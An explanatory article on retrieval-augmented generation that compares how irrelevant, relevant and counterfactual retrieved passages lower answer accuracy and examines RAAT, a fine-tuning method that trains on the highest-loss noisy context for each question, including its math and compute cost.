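# Training on the costliest type of retrieval noise in retrieval-augmented fine-tuning

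## Answering from retrieved passages and training on them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing how probable each possible next token is. A search component called the retriever first searches a document collection for passages that bear on the question, and the model receives those passages together with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model on its own stores facts in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts stored this way are hard to inspect or revise, while a document collection is easier to replace.

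Retrievers sometimes return bad passages, though, and these can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have responded by training models on examples that contain bad passages, and their methods differ in which ones they use and how often.

### From a question to an answer

For example, the answer to the question "What movie has the song on the road again?" is *Honeysuckle Rose*, a 1980 film for which Willie Nelson wrote the song.

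A retriever has to find a few useful passages among millions. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second did the same for the question. The retriever returned the passages whose vectors had the largest dot product with the question's vector. Because the networks learn from pairs of questions and relevant passages, they can match "movie" in a question with "film" in a passage, which a search by shared words cannot do.

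The top passages then go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) joined the top five into one block, put the question after it and told the model to reply with a short phrase. The passages that accompany a question are called its context. For the Nelson question, a good context includes an encyclopedia passage about how the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Nelson for a song. A retrieved passage that contains the correct answer, as this one does, is called a golden passage.

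Retrieval often returns no golden passage. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues put an answer-bearing passage in the top five for 65.2% of questions and in the top twenty for 78.4%. A standard keyword method did so in the top five for 42.9%. Even with the better retriever, none of the top five passages would contain the answer for about a third of the questions.

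A golden passage in the context doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, the Nelson question and its golden passage, followed by a second passage written by another language model. The second passage was about a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and it described that belief as a misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

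To measure this more generally, Amiraz and colleagues showed a model one irrelevant passage at a time and told it to abstain if the passage lacked the answer. They counted a passage as hard if the model's probability of answering anyway was above 0.8. Adding one hard passage beside the golden one lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points in the seven models they tested. In the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. How much harm a passage does depends on the model. For the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, the probability of answering was 1.00 in Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 in Llama-3.3-70B.

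Better search may not solve the problem. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second ranking stage to their retriever, the irrelevant passages that still ranked near the top were more distracting on average. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage that the ranking stage scores as relevant is also more likely to mislead the model that reads it.

### Fine-tuning and the generation loss

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task. Here each example consists of a question, a context and the correct answer. Training also needs a number for how far the model is from producing that answer, and the usual choice is the generation loss: the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. In the notation of Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language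 Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}'(\theta, x', y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x'$ for the question with its context, $y$ for the correct answer, $|y|$ for its length in tokens, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The logarithm is natural.

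Suppose that a model splits "Honeysuckle Rose" into three tokens, and that it gives them the following (invented) probabilities under two contexts.

| Token | Probability, golden passage alone | Negative log | Probability, distracting passage added | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| suckle | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Rose | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
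| Average (the loss) | | 0.127 | | 0.589 |

The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.68 to 0.17, and all of the drop comes from the first token. The formula computes each token's probability given the correct tokens before it, and few continuations are plausible after "Honey".

Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. One step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

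$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and Fang and colleagues used 0.000005. A small enough step on the second context in the table will raise the probability of "Honey" when the distracting passage is present. The model processes both contexts with the same parameters, so the step may also help or harm its answer in the first context, or it may have no effect there.

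### Minimizing the average or the worst case

The standard way to combine many examples is to minimize their average loss, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization. With $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}'(\theta, x'_i, y_i)$$

Every example has the same weight, so each kind of context affects the average loss in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If nine in ten contexts were like the first in the table and one in ten like the second, the average loss would be 0.17, and the failure on the second would be hard to notice. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 0.36. For retrieval, average training sets these proportions by hand by pairing each question with every one of its contexts and weighting them all equally.

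Adversarial training replaces the average over versions of an input with the worst version. It came out of work on image classifiers, which can fail on a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this aim into a formula, which for $n$ training images reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

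Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $L$ the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes an attacker may make to an image, and $\delta_i$ the change made to $x_i$. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that gives each image its highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The formula is appealing because a small worst loss for an image guarantees a small loss under every other allowed change. The guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it depends on actually reaching a small worst loss, for which Mądry and colleagues needed considerably larger networks than for ordinary classification. In retrieval, the allowed changes become different contexts for the same question. In the table above, the inner step would pick the context with loss 0.589 and leave the other one out of the update.

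### Scoring the answers

Researchers usually report two scores for short answers, both on a scale of 0 to 100. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, defines both so that punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" don't affect them.

- Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer: "Honeysuckle Rose." counts as correct, and "the film Honeysuckle Rose" does not.
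- F1 measures word overlap, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall: "the film Honeysuckle Rose" has precision 2/3 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8, or 80.

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. Even people don't reach 100 on either score. When the *SQuAD* researchers scored one person's answers against other people's, they got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, and most of the disagreements were over inessential words. Some groups use a looser rule. Amiraz and colleagues, for example, count any answer that contains the reference as correct, so their accuracies are not comparable with EM.

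EM depends on the format of an answer as well as its correctness. Ding and colleagues measured an average EM of 2.21 for Llama-2-7b-chat before fine-tuning and 39.34 after fine-tuning on golden passages. Its F1 before fine-tuning was already 14.08, so much of the jump in EM must come from learning to reply in a few words. Comparing two fine-tuned models therefore shows much more about the effect of bad passages than comparing a fine-tuned model with one that hasn't been fine-tuned.

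### Why golden passages alone may not be enough

The obvious training set pairs each question with a golden passage, so it contains no case in which the passage is wrong. For the Nelson question, a model can reach a low loss by copying whatever film title is in the context. If the prompt also contains the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, there are two titles to copy, and this training gives the model no practice in choosing between them.

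Models seem to copy wrong answers from retrieved passages. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) examined Natural Questions cases that a prompted model got right without retrieval and wrong with a low-ranked passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases. The figure was 37% with randomly chosen passages, so copying doesn't explain all the errors.

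Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B only on golden passages, then tested it with one bad passage added to the golden one. EM was 74.03 with the golden passage alone. It fell only slightly, to 72.73, when the added passage was unrelated, but dropped to 66.33 when the passage was on the right topic but lacked the answer, and to 65.40 when it gave a false answer. These three types of noise are central to the rest of the subject.

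Mixing bad passages into the training data helps, mostly when the test passage is also bad. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B either on the top search result only or on an equal mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. The model trained on the mixture scored higher on average by 0.2 points when the test passage was the top result, 0.4 when it was low-ranked and 3.2 when it was random. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam, for which a student should practise with the book open and learn which pages to skip. Their Llama-2 7B model, fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents, scored 61.06 on a test about calling software from the Hugging Face library, but only 42.59 when given retrieved documents at test time. A version trained with both golden and distracting documents scored 74.00 (59.07 when the training answers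 left out the written reasoning).

There is evidence on the other side. Ding and colleagues compared training on golden passages with training on passages drawn at random from each question's search results. Llama-3-8B did better with the random passages, with an average EM of 48.30 against 46.01. The smallest model they tried, with half a billion parameters, did better with golden passages, scoring 19.32 against 16.27 on Natural Questions. A weak model may first need clean examples to learn the task at all. Their golden set was not purely golden, however, because it used the top-ranked passage when none of the twenty retrieved had the answer.

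Adding bad passages to the training data can also lower accuracy. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either ordinary search results or a set rich in hard distracting passages. On Natural Questions, the second set raised accuracy from 21.0% to 32.0% where the context lacked the answer, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% where the context had it. Half of the examples in the hard set contained no golden passage, so neither change can be attributed entirely to the hardness of the distractors.

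Recent recipes mix types of retrieval noise in different ways. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the lower half of the retrieved list with partially relevant and irrelevant passages during training. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a model to summarize retrieved passages and gives special attention to those with factual errors, because they affected performance more than irrelevant ones. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods for using a single objective for wholly irrelevant and partially relevant contexts, although the model may need to abstain on the first and pick out the useful part of the second.

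All of these choices are made in advance. Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT), the method of Fang and colleagues, instead trains the model, for each question, on whichever context currently gives the highest loss. Which of several kinds of bad passage should a model be trained on, and does training on the kind with the highest loss leave it worse at handling the others?

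## Three types of retrieval noise

Fang and colleagues sort unhelpful passages into three types. Irrelevant noise is off the question's topic, relevant noise is on the topic but lacks the answer, and counterfactual noise is on the topic but gives a wrong answer. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) use the same three types in *RbFT*, a later fine-tuning method, but call relevant noise "noisy documents". Their example is the question "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?"

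| Type | Example passage |
|---|---|
| Golden | A passage that places "Time" on *The Dark Side of the Moon* |
| Relevant noise | A general overview of Pink Floyd that doesn't name the album |
| Irrelevant noise | An introduction to another band, Nirvana |
| Counterfactual noise | A passage that places "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* |

### How RAG-Bench builds each type

Fang and colleagues trained and tested RAAT on a benchmark of their own, RAG-Bench. Its questions come from Natural Questions and two other public datasets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. For each question, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues (DPR) returned ten Wikipedia passages, and the group kept only questions with at least two golden passages among the ten. The passages for each question then come from the following sources:

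- They identified golden passages by string matching for the answer.
- For relevant noise, they took the most pertinent of the retrieved passages that lack the answer.
- For irrelevant noise, they drew a random passage from the search results of another question.
- For counterfactual noise, they took one of the two golden passages at random and replaced the answer with a wrong one that ChatGPT had made up from the right one.

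Two golden passages are needed because of the counterfactual ones. With only one, the context would contain the same text twice, with a name changed in one copy. Fang and colleagues call the labels manually annotated in the notes to their published code, but the procedure they describe there is the string matching above.

The group drew 1,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions per dataset from those that passed the filter, for totals of 4,500 and 3,000, plus 300 for validation. The filter kept only 1,833 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, 7,010 of 11,313 in TriviaQA and 1,057 of 2,032 in WebQuestions. It removed the questions on which the retriever did worst, so RAG-Bench is probably easier than the full datasets.

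### Passages that don't fit the types

String matching can err in both directions. Suppose a passage places "Time" on the band's 1973 album with a prism on the cover. A person could work out the answer, but RAG-Bench would class the passage as relevant noise because it lacks the words "The Dark Side of the Moon". Answers often differ from the reference only in wording. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) includes an error analysis on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, in which 52% of the predictions scored as wrong meant the same as a reference answer. For this reason, besides matching strings, Amiraz and colleagues ran a model that judges whether one text implies another, and excluded any passage that implied the right answer.

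A passage can also contain the answer without supporting it. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a manual check of the top three DPR passages for 20 Natural Questions examples in which at least one passage contained the answer. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. One question asked who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883, a US civil service law. A retrieved passage named the right body, the United States Civil Service Commission, but only in stating that the Act's author later became its first chairman. RAG-Bench would class this passage as golden. Replacing the Commission's name with another agency's would make the passage false, but it still wouldn't answer the question, so it would be closer to relevant noise than to counterfactual noise. The sample is small, but RAG-Bench uses the same retriever and the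 same test for a golden passage.

Many wrong answers in real collections are outdated and were once right, unlike the false names in RAG-Bench's counterfactual passages. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts classify the disagreements among Google results for 458 queries, and the experts attributed 62 to outdated information. For example, sources gave the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage as 35, 37 or 38, depending on their date. Cattan and colleagues want a model to disregard the unreliable source when the cause is misinformation, but to prefer the newest source when the cause is outdated information, and training on swapped names gives no practice in comparing dates.

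The reference answer may be wrong. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), a study of training data for search, includes an example about when professional ice hockey was established. The passage labelled as correct gives 1997, while one labelled as a non-answer gives the right year, 1917. A system that relies on these labels would treat the passage with the right year as noise.

Some passages support another valid answer. "Time" is also on *Echoes*, Pink Floyd's 2001 compilation. If the reference lists only *The Dark Side of the Moon*, RAG-Bench would class a passage about *Echoes* as relevant noise, and training would push the model away from a correct answer. In the AmbigQA analysis, another 28% of the "wrong" predictions were valid answers that the annotators had missed. Cattan and colleagues put 115 of their 458 queries in a category for compatible answers, which also covers vague questions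 whose answer depends on a detail such as the city. They picked queries likely to produce disagreement, so their shares don't carry over to ordinary searches.

The line between irrelevant and relevant noise is also unclear. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits relevant noise into passages about the right entities, passages with the right kind of fact about other entities, and passages with only general background. Under this scheme, a list of Nirvana songs by album would be relevant noise for the Pink Floyd question, but in RAG-Bench it would be irrelevant noise if it came from another question's search results. Liu and colleagues also warn that real retrieval errors may not fit neatly into any of these categories.

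Worst-case selection compares losses regardless of how the noise is labeled, so putting a passage in the wrong noise category matters less than an error that makes a correct answer count as wrong. With the latter error, a context may have a high loss even when the model answers correctly.

### What each type costs an untuned model

Fang and colleagues tested six models on RAG-Bench before any fine-tuning of their own. They gave each model the golden passage, either alone or with one noise passage, and scored its answers by F1.

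| Model | Golden alone | With irrelevant | With relevant | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 |
| Llama-2 13B | 69.27 | 63.25 | 62.27 | 62.07 |
| Llama-2 70B | 71.43 | 70.05 | 65.97 | 63.91 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.57 | 61.48 | 55.50 | 53.26 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.45 | 66.71 | 61.88 | 58.65 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 73.98 | 72.24 | 70.65 | 69.00 |

In all six models, irrelevant passages lower the score least and counterfactual passages lower it most. The order is the same for EM. Larger models generally lose less, but the improvement depends on the type of noise. In the Llama-2 family, an irrelevant passage lowers the score by 9.4 points at 7B, 6.0 at 13B and 1.4 at 70B, while a counterfactual passage lowers it by 13.8, 7.2 and 7.5 points. A likely reason is that a stronger model can recognize off-topic text, but two passages that contradict each other may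 contain no clue about which is right, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

Part of the drop from the golden passage alone may come from having more text to read. This can't explain much of the difference between the three noise contexts, since each adds one passage. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested this by keeping the number and length of passages fixed. They gave two small models a golden excerpt with 19 top-ranked excerpts that lacked the answer, then replaced 15 of the 19 with excerpts from far down the ranking. For Phi-2, EM was 52.5 with the golden excerpt alone, 24.5 with the top-ranked distractors and 30.5 after the replacement. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 51.5, 22.0 and 26.5, but the gain from the replacement was not statistically significant.

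So passages on the topic do some harm beyond that caused by their length, but most of the loss remained after the replacement. Four top-ranked distractors were still in the context, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining loss is due to length. With longer excerpts (80 words instead of 50), the replacement didn't improve Qwen's EM at all.

Relevant noise also varies a lot in how much it distracts a model. When Amiraz and colleagues added a passage that a model had at most a 20% chance of answering from, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 80.1%. With a hard passage (above 80%), it fell to 73.9%. Among the passages they had a language model write, those merely on a related topic were the least distracting, and those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage is one of the most distracting kind. It names a wrong answer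 and correctly denies it, so it doesn't fit well into either relevant or counterfactual noise.

Newer models are still vulnerable, and not all of them follow the order in the table. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with random documents and with "hard negatives", misleading passages that a language model wrote for each question. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that need several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with hard negatives. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0, 41.0 and 63.3, so random documents hurt it far more than hard negatives did.

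The ranking of noise types by harm can also change with the measure. Liu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, with the golden passage and two noise passages in the context, and tested how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Counterfactual passages did the most harm, lowering the separation score by 9.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8.6% for irrelevant passages and 4.6% for relevant ones.

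### When the golden passage is gone

In RAG-Bench the golden passage always stays in the prompt, so the model can copy the answer, and a noise passage does harm only by distracting the model from it. Tu and colleagues removed this guarantee by retrieving five passages per question and replacing each one, with a set probability, with a passage of one noise type. They drew irrelevant passages at random from the whole corpus and relevant ones from below rank 50 in the search results. For counterfactual noise, they used Llama-3.2-3B to generate a wrong answer and rewrite the original passages to fit it. The table gives the untuned models' EM, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (whose questions need several facts).

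| Model | Share replaced | Relevant | Irrelevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 38.2 | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 16.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 36.1 | 36.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 15.9 | 12.4 | 8.9 |

With the original search results, Llama scored 43.8 and Qwen 41.8. At 40% replacement, most contexts still contain some of those results. As in RAG-Bench, counterfactual passages lower scores most, but here relevant and irrelevant ones have about the same effect. When every passage is bad, irrelevant noise lowers Llama's score most, while counterfactual noise still lowers Qwen's most. Llama's gap is wider in F1, at 9.5 with irrelevant passages and 15.4 with counterfactual ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that counterfactual documents have the greatest impact, but these Llama figures are an exception.

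Both models did better without any retrieval, when Llama scored 26.5 and Qwen 20.8. Their prompt included an instruction to answer from the documents, which they seem to have followed even when the documents were useless. For example, the untuned Llama was asked whether Pago Pago's or Chattanooga's airport is closer to its city's business district. Given passages about a baseball pitcher and about farming in Paraguay, it answered "Neither". It may well have known more, since the fine-tuned version answered correctly when given the same two passages.

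Relevant noise was the least harmful type here, perhaps because an overview of Pink Floyd helps a model recall the band's albums. The way the group chose these passages probably matters too, since passages from below rank 50 are likely to be weaker distractors than the top-ranked ones in RAG-Bench. Because the group chose them by rank, some may also contain the answer.

The most harmful type of noise therefore depends on whether the answer is still in the context. A model mainly has to find the right text and rely on it when the context includes a golden passage, but otherwise it has to ignore the context and answer from memory. RAAT's four training contexts all include a golden passage, so its selection rule compares noise types only when the answer is in the context.

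### How distracting real search results are

RAG-Bench adds one passage of a chosen type, but a search engine returns a mixture. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured how distracting real results are for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. It used the same threshold for a hard distractor as Amiraz and colleagues, and a language model judged relevance, which avoids some string-matching errors. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten passages from dense retrievers included at least one hard distractor. Better retrievers again returned more distracting passages.

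In a controlled test with a relevant passage among weak distractors, replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The drop was larger when the hard distractor was last in the list than when it was in the middle. With real search results, however, arranging the passages in a particular order made no significant difference compared with shuffling them. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so an order that favors one also favors the other.

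Most of these hard distractors would count as relevant noise in RAG-Bench. Counterfactual passages, the most harmful type in that benchmark, seem to be much rarer in ordinary search. Even though Cattan and colleagues looked for queries with conflicting results, their experts attributed only 5 of the 458 to misinformation. The group explains that search engines already demote unreliable pages. A private document collection may have no such filter, and an attacker could plant false passages in it. But for a system that searches the open web, a rule that selects the noise type with the highest loss may devote much of the training to passages the system will seldom encounter.

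## Selecting the costliest context for each question

RAAT pairs every training question with four contexts, computes the generation loss under each, and updates the model on the largest loss. This worst-case selection is the core of the method, but Fang and colleagues also add two terms to the loss, which makes it harder to tell how much the selection contributes.

### The algorithm

For the Pink Floyd question, one context is the golden passage alone. The other three add the Nirvana passage, the overview of Pink Floyd or the passage with the wrong album. The correct answer is the same in all four. Fang and colleagues write the objective as

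$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{da \in DA} \mathcal{L}(\theta, da(x), y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $x$ a question, $y$ its answer, $DA$ the set of four contexts and $da(x)$ the question together with one of them. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training questions. This is the adversarial training formula with a list of four contexts in place of the set of image changes. A program can find the largest of four losses exactly by computing all of them, whereas an attack on an image has to search among far too many possible changes to try each one.

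In pseudocode, worst-case selection looks like this:

```
for each pass through the training data:
    for each question x with correct answer y:
        contexts = [golden,
                    golden + irrelevant,
                    golden + relevant,
                    golden + counterfactual]
        for k = 1 to 4:
            loss[k] = generation_loss(model, x, contexts[k], y)
        worst = the k with the largest loss[k]
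        take one gradient step on loss[worst]
```

The four losses are averages over the tokens of the same answer, so the answer's length doesn't affect which is largest. The selected context is always the one in which the model gives the correct answer the lowest probability. The model trains on that context even if it answers correctly there and does well in the other three.

The golden passage alone is one of the four contexts, so the selected context may contain no noise. This can happen when a second passage makes the question easier, for instance if the overview of Pink Floyd helps the model interpret a terse golden passage. The rule doesn't reserve a share of training for clean contexts or for any type of noise. Each question gets its own selection, so the model may train on a counterfactual passage for one question and on a golden passage alone for the next.

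### An example with four losses

Suppose the model has the following invented losses on the Pink Floyd question. The third column shows $e^{-\ell}$ for each loss $\ell$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

| Context | Loss at first visit | Mean token probability | Loss at second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
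| With relevant noise | 1.1 | 0.33 | **1.1** |
| With counterfactual noise | **1.3** | 0.27 | 1.0 |

At the first visit, the counterfactual context has the largest loss, so the training step uses that context. Average training would instead minimize the mean of the four losses, which is 0.825 at this visit, and would give each context's gradient a weight of one quarter.

By the second visit, the counterfactual loss has fallen to 1.0, below the relevant-noise loss of 1.1, so the model trains on the context with relevant noise. If that loss then falls below 1.0, the counterfactual loss is the largest again. Over enough visits, training would alternate between the two contexts and lower both losses, perhaps until they reached 0.5 and the context with irrelevant noise was selected too.

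The table leaves the other three losses unchanged between visits, which is unrealistic because the model processes all four contexts with the same parameters. A step on the counterfactual context could train the model to check a passage against the information already in its parameters, and this might lower the relevant loss too. In that case, the counterfactual loss could remain the largest even at 1.0. Steps on other questions also change the losses. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, each question came up only twice, so the context selected for it could change at most once, usually after thousands of steps on other questions.

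### The gradient of a maximum

A training step needs the gradient of the largest loss, and it may seem that a program would have to account for the possible switch from one context to another. Usually it can ignore this. At the first visit above, the counterfactual loss is ahead by 0.2. All four losses change continuously with the parameters, so after a small enough change in the parameters the counterfactual loss is still the largest. Within that range, the maximum and the counterfactual loss are the same function, so they have the same gradient:

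$$\nabla_\theta \max_{k} \mathcal{L}'_k(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'_{k^*}(\theta), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \mathcal{L}'_k(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'_k$ is the generation loss under context $k$, and $k^*$ is the context with the largest loss. Average training gives each of the four gradients a weight of ¼, while worst-case selection gives the gradient for $k^*$ a weight of 1 and the others 0. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) use the same identity in *MaxUp* for the worst of several altered copies of a training example. For attacks on images, Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivatives of a maximum.

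The argument breaks down when two losses tie for the largest. Suppose that the relevant and counterfactual losses are both 1.1, and that small changes $u$ and $v$ in two of the parameters affect them as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{rel}} = 1.1 + u + v, \qquad \mathcal{L}'_{\text{cf}} = 1.1 - 2u + v$$

The gradient of the counterfactual loss is $(-2, 1)$. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 sets $u = 0.2$ and $v = -0.1$. The counterfactual loss falls to 0.6, but the relevant loss rises to 1.2, so the largest loss increases. A smaller learning rate reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it. Lowering $v$ by 0.1 without changing $u$ would have reduced both losses to 1.0.

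*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. In the counterexample, a gradient descent step computed at a worst-case input raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. When several inputs tie for the highest loss, a step lowers the maximum only if it lowers every tied loss, and a descent step on just one of them may not do this.

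Four contexts with different text should very rarely have exactly equal losses. Near-ties are more likely, and a large step can still lower one loss too far, leaving another higher. This matters less for RAAT, whose learning rate is only 0.000005, than for a method that takes large steps.

### The cost of selection

Computing a loss takes a forward pass through the model, and computing its gradient takes an additional backward pass. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (Balles, Archambeau and Zappella, 2023) puts the computation for a backward pass at about twice that for a forward pass. Training on the average loss over four contexts takes four forward and four backward passes, or 12 units if a forward pass is one unit. Training only on the context with the highest loss takes four forward passes and one backward pass, or 6 units.

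The total is 6 units only if the program keeps the intermediate results of the forward passes until it knows which context it will use. Balles and colleagues say this is infeasible in current software for their own method, so they run the selected examples forward a second time. Doing the same for one context out of four brings the total to 7 units, or 58% of the compute that averaging uses.

The amount of computation saved grows with the number of contexts. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* mentions a benchmark with seven noise types, and notes that training against such a fine division of noise takes a lot of computation. With one context for each noise type and one containing only the golden passage, each question would have eight contexts.

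| Method | Four contexts | Eight contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Average training | 12 | 24 |
| Selection, intermediate results kept | 6 | 10 |
| Selection, chosen context run again | 7 | 11 |

Selection needs at least a third of the computation of average training, however many contexts there are, because it still runs a forward pass on every context. These figures are based on contexts of equal length, although the context containing only the golden passage is shorter than the others.

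### Two additions to the loss

The published method does more than select. It adds a spread penalty, which grows with the difference between the largest and smallest of the four losses. It also adds a noise-classification loss, for which an extra layer predicts from the model's internal state which of the four kinds of context the model has received. With the weights that Fang and colleagues chose, the full loss is

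$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} + 0.1\,R) + C$$

where $\mathcal{L}'_{\max}$ is the largest generation loss, $R$ the spread penalty and $C$ the classification loss.

RAAT computes the classification loss on all four contexts, so the three that aren't selected still contribute some gradient. This gradient trains the model to represent the type of noise, and it affects the answer only indirectly. If the Nirvana passage isn't in the selected context, the classification loss trains the model to recognize an off-topic passage, but not to name the album when that passage is present.

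The additions also use up most of the compute saved. To train the language model as well as the extra layer, a classification loss on four contexts needs a backward pass through each of them, which brings the compute back to about that of average training. Fang and colleagues say they aim to reduce training overhead but don't report training times.

To see whether their models had learned to recognize noise, the researchers plotted each model's internal state at the last token of the input. In the model trained with RAAT, the counterfactual contexts formed a separate group, while the other three kinds stayed close together. The groups were less clear in models trained on golden passages or with the recipe of Yoran and colleagues. The plot doesn't include a model trained with RAAT but without the classification loss. Training on counterfactual passages might produce the separation even without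 that loss, since noticing a contradiction helps the model choose the right answer.

### Earlier methods that train on the worst version

Fang and colleagues connect their method to earlier work on altered text. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) distinguishes two ways of adding altered examples to training. Offline augmentation creates the examples once, against a fixed model, and then trains a new model on them. Online augmentation creates them during training, against the model's current state.

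One of their online methods closely resembles RAAT's rule. It makes 1,000 random rewordings of a text by swapping in synonyms, then trains on the one for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability. For comparison, they also added 12 random rewordings of each text to the training data without using the model to select them. The table shows the share of test examples on which the model stayed correct under two search-based attacks, and the training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and IMDB consists of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

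| Training | BoolQ | Time | IMDB | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| All of 12 random rewordings | 63.0% | 13.2 | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| Worst of 1,000 random rewordings | 66.0% | 280.4 | 68.5% | 249.3 |

Selecting the worst rewording gave the better result on both datasets, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came without any selection. RAAT avoids the enormous amount of computation because it has only four candidates, but the worst of four is less likely to be much worse than the rest.

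Another difference is that Ivgi and Berant filled half of each training batch with unaltered examples, while RAAT trains on the golden passage alone only when that passage gives the largest loss. RAAT is also only partly online, because Fang and colleagues fixed the passages before training and published them. The model's current state determines which passage it trains on but not what the passage contains. The counterfactual passage for the Pink Floyd question would always name *Wish You Were Here*, even if another album had become more likely to mislead the model.

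*MaxUp* applies the same rule to images. Gong and colleagues make several randomly altered copies of each training example and take the gradient step on the copy with the largest loss. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they used four copies with an existing technique that pastes patches of some images into others. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% in the ResNet-50 network and from 79.83% to 80.26% in the larger ResNet-101. They mainly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, with resistance to attacks as a secondary benefit.

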